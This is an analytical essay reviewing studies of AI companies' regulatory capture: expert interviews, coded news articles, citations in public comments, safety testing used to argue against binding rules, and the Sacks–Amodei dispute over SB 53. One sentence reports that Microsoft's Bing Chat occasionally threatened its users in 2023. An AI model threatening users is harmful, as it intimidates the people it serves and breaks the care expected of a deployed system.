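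These interviews are good evidence that the practices exist, because several interviewees had seen them firsthand, but much weaker evidence of how well the practices work, because someone who has attended industry dinners can't know how a senator would have voted without them. The interviewer's table may also have prompted people to name channels they would not have thought of themselves.

The ranking is also uncertain. Even if Wei and colleagues had picked their experts at random, 13 out of 17 would be compatible with anywhere from about 50% to 93% of all experts naming advocacy. Some of the answers are also probably out of date. Only four interviewees called donations and gifts important, but that was a year and a half before Leading the Future started raising millions of dollars.

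Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more that capture would lead to weak rules, or none, than to strict rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed effects on competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars anyway.

### Counting capture in the news

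In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) think policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. They listed 27 patterns, which they call mechanisms of capture, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate, which they call narrative capture, and evasion of existing law.

The choice of articles strongly affects these totals. Twenty-five came from a collection of stories the researchers had chosen because they were about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles in the researchers' collection but only 2 of the 75 from Reuters.

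The Reuters sample is better but still selective. The researchers kept headlines containing words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "rule", then chose by hand the ones that looked relevant to AI regulation. They found at least one pattern in 64 of the 75 articles (85%). Because these articles covered companies and regulators at moments when companies had unusual reason to lobby, that figure is a poor guide to how often the patterns occur in an ordinary month.

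Two members of the team coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, agreed on at least one pattern for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. Some disagreement is unsurprising with 27 patterns to choose from, but the final figures depend on how the pairs settled their differences, and another team could have settled them differently. One coder labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The team later decided that coercion required an explicit threat and dropped the label.

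A bigger problem is that the patterns include lobbying, sponsoring a conference and complaining about unfair rules, all of which a company can do without getting the policy it wants. Wei and colleagues define capture more narrowly, requiring both industry influence on policymakers and a result that harms the public. By that definition, a company that ignores copyright law and then loses in court is not an example of capture.

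Evasion can turn into capture if officials learn to tolerate it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how Facebook let advertisers target housing adverts by race, and said enforcers had let rules against such practices go unenforced for as long as ten years. But the interviewee blamed officials' failure to understand the technology, which is different from companies persuading them not to enforce the rules.

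Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these patterns changed a regulation. The list is a useful guide to what investigators might look for, but news stories that report the 249 instances without this warning will mislead people into thinking each one is a captured decision.

### Whether "regulation stifles innovation" is capture

The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. Birhane and colleagues coded these claims separately from the 27 patterns, as narratives that companies and officials use to justify capture. However, one of the patterns is a government adopting the industry's framing, so a coder could record an instance of capture if a minister says a proposed rule would slow innovation.

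The minister may be right. A rule that requires $20 million of testing would stop a start-up with $5 million from releasing a model, while OpenAI could easily afford it. The claim would be much less convincing if the rule exempted small companies. Whether it is true depends on the rule, so noting who else has made it doesn't settle the question.

Better evidence of capture would show that a minister copied a company's figures without checking them, refused to meet critics, and then weakened a rule that would have done more good than harm. News articles rarely report all of that. Critics can also answer the industry's arguments directly, and readers can judge those answers without knowing anyone's motives. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that AI creates national security problems but argues that countries need stronger regulation to deal with them, and that dropping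 safeguards to win a race makes everyone less safe.

### Who supplies the evidence

US agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments before they make a rule. Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence in these comments than most other groups did. They started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, unusable files and 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They used a language model to find the citations and tested it against comments that people had labelled by hand. They then estimated how many sources each type of commenter cites, adjusting for length and allowing for differences between notices and organisations.

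| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations they fund.

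Citations are an imperfect measure of evidence. A company that describes its own unpublished tests in detail adds nothing to the citation count, although officials may find that description very useful. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports that commenters attached to their comments. Their "business" category covers every kind of company, so the average may not describe OpenAI or Anthropic well.

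Citing more evidence doesn't necessarily bring more influence either. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research finding that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules, which found that when agencies referred to a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. If businesses have more influence while citing less, it probably comes from something other than the evidence they cite.

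Companies also produce some of the research that others cite. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. A university that cites one of those papers in a public comment looks independent in Tran and colleagues' data, even though a company produced the evidence.

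Companies never publish some of the evidence about their products. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that occasionally threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining the cause. Perlman found something similar with pesticides, where the company that knows most about a product decides what the regulator learns.

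Casper and colleagues are suspicious of demands that lawmakers wait for more evidence. Tobacco and oil companies used such demands to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy, because it did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, the World Labs co-founder who later advised Governor Newsom.

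The comparison with tobacco shows only that the argument can be misused. A scientist with no financial interest would argue much the same if the evidence really were thin, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people with very different views have made the argument about AI. They sensibly propose starting with laws that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies document and report risks. A company that opposes a strict rule because too little is known should find it hard to oppose a law that would produce more evidence.

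### Safety research as a reason not to regulate

A company can also use its own safety work to argue against a law. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) distinguish technologies that help a company avoid an existing law from those that help it influence the next one. They borrow this distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing software weakened copyright law.

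Their examples of avoidance include *federated learning*, which trains a model on data that stays on users' own devices. In 2021 Google told the EU that such privacy techniques would make it difficult to give regulators the direct access to datasets that the draft AI Act required. The technique may protect users, but it would also have given Google a reason not to show officials its data.

Yew and Judge's main example of influencing future law is testing AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic present their tests as rigorous enough to use in deciding when to tighten their own safeguards. But both have told governments that the science of testing is "nascent", and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which more research makes voluntary policies look more scientific, while the need for more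 research keeps delaying binding rules.

Both claims can be true. A company that misreads a test can change its policy next month, but a legislature may take years to correct a law. The immaturity of the science is therefore a fair objection to a law that sets a pass mark, but a poor one to a law that requires companies to run tests and publish the results, since that would help the science mature.

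Yew and Judge rely on companies' official submissions and public statements. These sources show how safety work can serve a company's interests, but not why the company does it. Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques are useless or that the companies are insincere. They report that Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and that the final act exempted much of it. Many small developers and academics wanted the same exemption, so it may not have resulted from Google's request.

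### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people should be both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, responded by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

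Dario Amodei replied a week later. He pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

Amodei's first point is stronger. Anthropic's start-up customers mostly build products on its models, so it could want them to thrive while hoping that no new company learns to train a rival model. The exemption also protects potential rivals, at least until they are large.

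There is also some evidence that Clark's concern came before his financial interest in Anthropic. In January 2020, while Clark worked at OpenAI, he and Hadfield argued in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) that governments were too slow and had too little money to keep up with AI. They proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI companies. Anthropic did not exist yet, and OpenAI did not start selling access to its models until five months later.

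This makes it unlikely that Clark invented his fears to help Anthropic, but Anthropic may still consider its profits when choosing its present requests. OpenAI already had investors in 2020, and a sincere fear can also benefit a company commercially.

Sacks had his own interests, since he invested in technology companies and the White House wanted to override state AI laws. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of regulatory capture when the accusation suits them. They cite L. Adler's research on Boston, where accusations of capture helped legitimise taxi deregulation. Anyone who wants to defeat a rule can say that a big company must be behind it, and voters who distrust big companies may believe this without reading the bill.

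An accusation can be correct even if the accuser benefits from making it. Uber stood to gain by pointing out that taxi rules protected taxi owners, but the rules often did protect them. Neither Sacks's investments nor Anthropic's revenue shows whether Sacks is right. That depends on whom the law burdens, and on that question SB 53 supports Amodei's position.

Some people argue on principle that government's role should stay small because regulators can be captured. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI companies could capture a central regulator even without corruption. It adds that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens might try to use the regulator to protect themselves. This worry is reasonable, but handing regulation to private bodies would not remove it. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described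 AI auditors who attend the same events as the companies they assess and may have financial reasons to go easy on them.

The Trump administration later moved closer to the position Sacks had attacked. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the administration reviving an idea its own officials had once mocked, that the government should review powerful models before their release. Officials may have changed their position because they had seen what the new models could do. That is a simpler explanation than the one someone who agrees with Sacks could give, that the fear-mongering had worked.

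### Whether officials can manage without the industry

Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with Leading the Future, told Chalfant that regulating AI without working closely with its builders was a "dangerous fantasy" and would produce rules that were outdated as soon as they were written. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But Vivek Chilukuri, the think-tank researcher who made a similar case to Chalfant, thinks governments often don't know what questions to ask.

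Industry representatives tend to mix useful information with lobbying. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress helpful information that only they had, mixed with points that suited their employer. Someone without their expertise would have struggled to separate the two.

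AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that the US government had already deferred to the industry's expertise. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with a federal institute on testing their models, while much of the industry was fighting the duties in SB 1047. Companies evidently prefer sharing knowledge to accepting duties, but the knowledge is still useful, because an official who has tested a model is better placed to write a rule for it.

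Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build up their own expertise and find independent funding for outside researchers. Companies already help fund some technical posts in government, and the former staffer said that having more technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. The experts may be preventing bad laws, or they may be bringing the industry's assumptions with them. If the public paid their salaries, there would be less reason to suspect them of favoring the industry.

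### Founders as distinct from their companies

None of these studies was designed to compare founders with hired executives. Wei and colleagues come closest in their discussion of status. A think-tank employee in Europe told them that elected officials want to be near "the cool tech CEO", and an American economist described an executive who had a bigger say in policy debates because of their charm and many friendships. Famous founders probably benefit from such status more than most people, but a hired chief executive with the same fame and charm might benefit just as much.

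Cédric O criticized technology companies as a French minister, but after joining Mistral he lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped the company. Wei and colleagues call him a co-founder, while Birhane and colleagues call him a shareholder and adviser. Either way, his influence probably came more from having been in government than from starting a company, and Mistral could have hired a former minister for the same purpose.

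The coded documents provide even less evidence about founders. Tran and colleagues sorted comments by type of organisation, so a founder's letter would count the same as one from a junior policy officer at the same company. Birhane and colleagues selected headlines using a list of words in which "Musk" was the only person's name. Their Reuters sample may therefore include more about Elon Musk's activities than any other founder's, for reasons unrelated to his influence.

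Yew and Judge quote the Anthropic letter that called the science of testing nascent, signed by Amodei, a founder, and a similar OpenAI submission signed by Anna Makanju, a hired executive. This is a small comparison, but since a founder and a rival company's employee made nearly the same argument, the founder's personal beliefs are probably not needed to explain it. Both companies stood to gain from more research and fewer fixed rules, and both may also have been right about the science.
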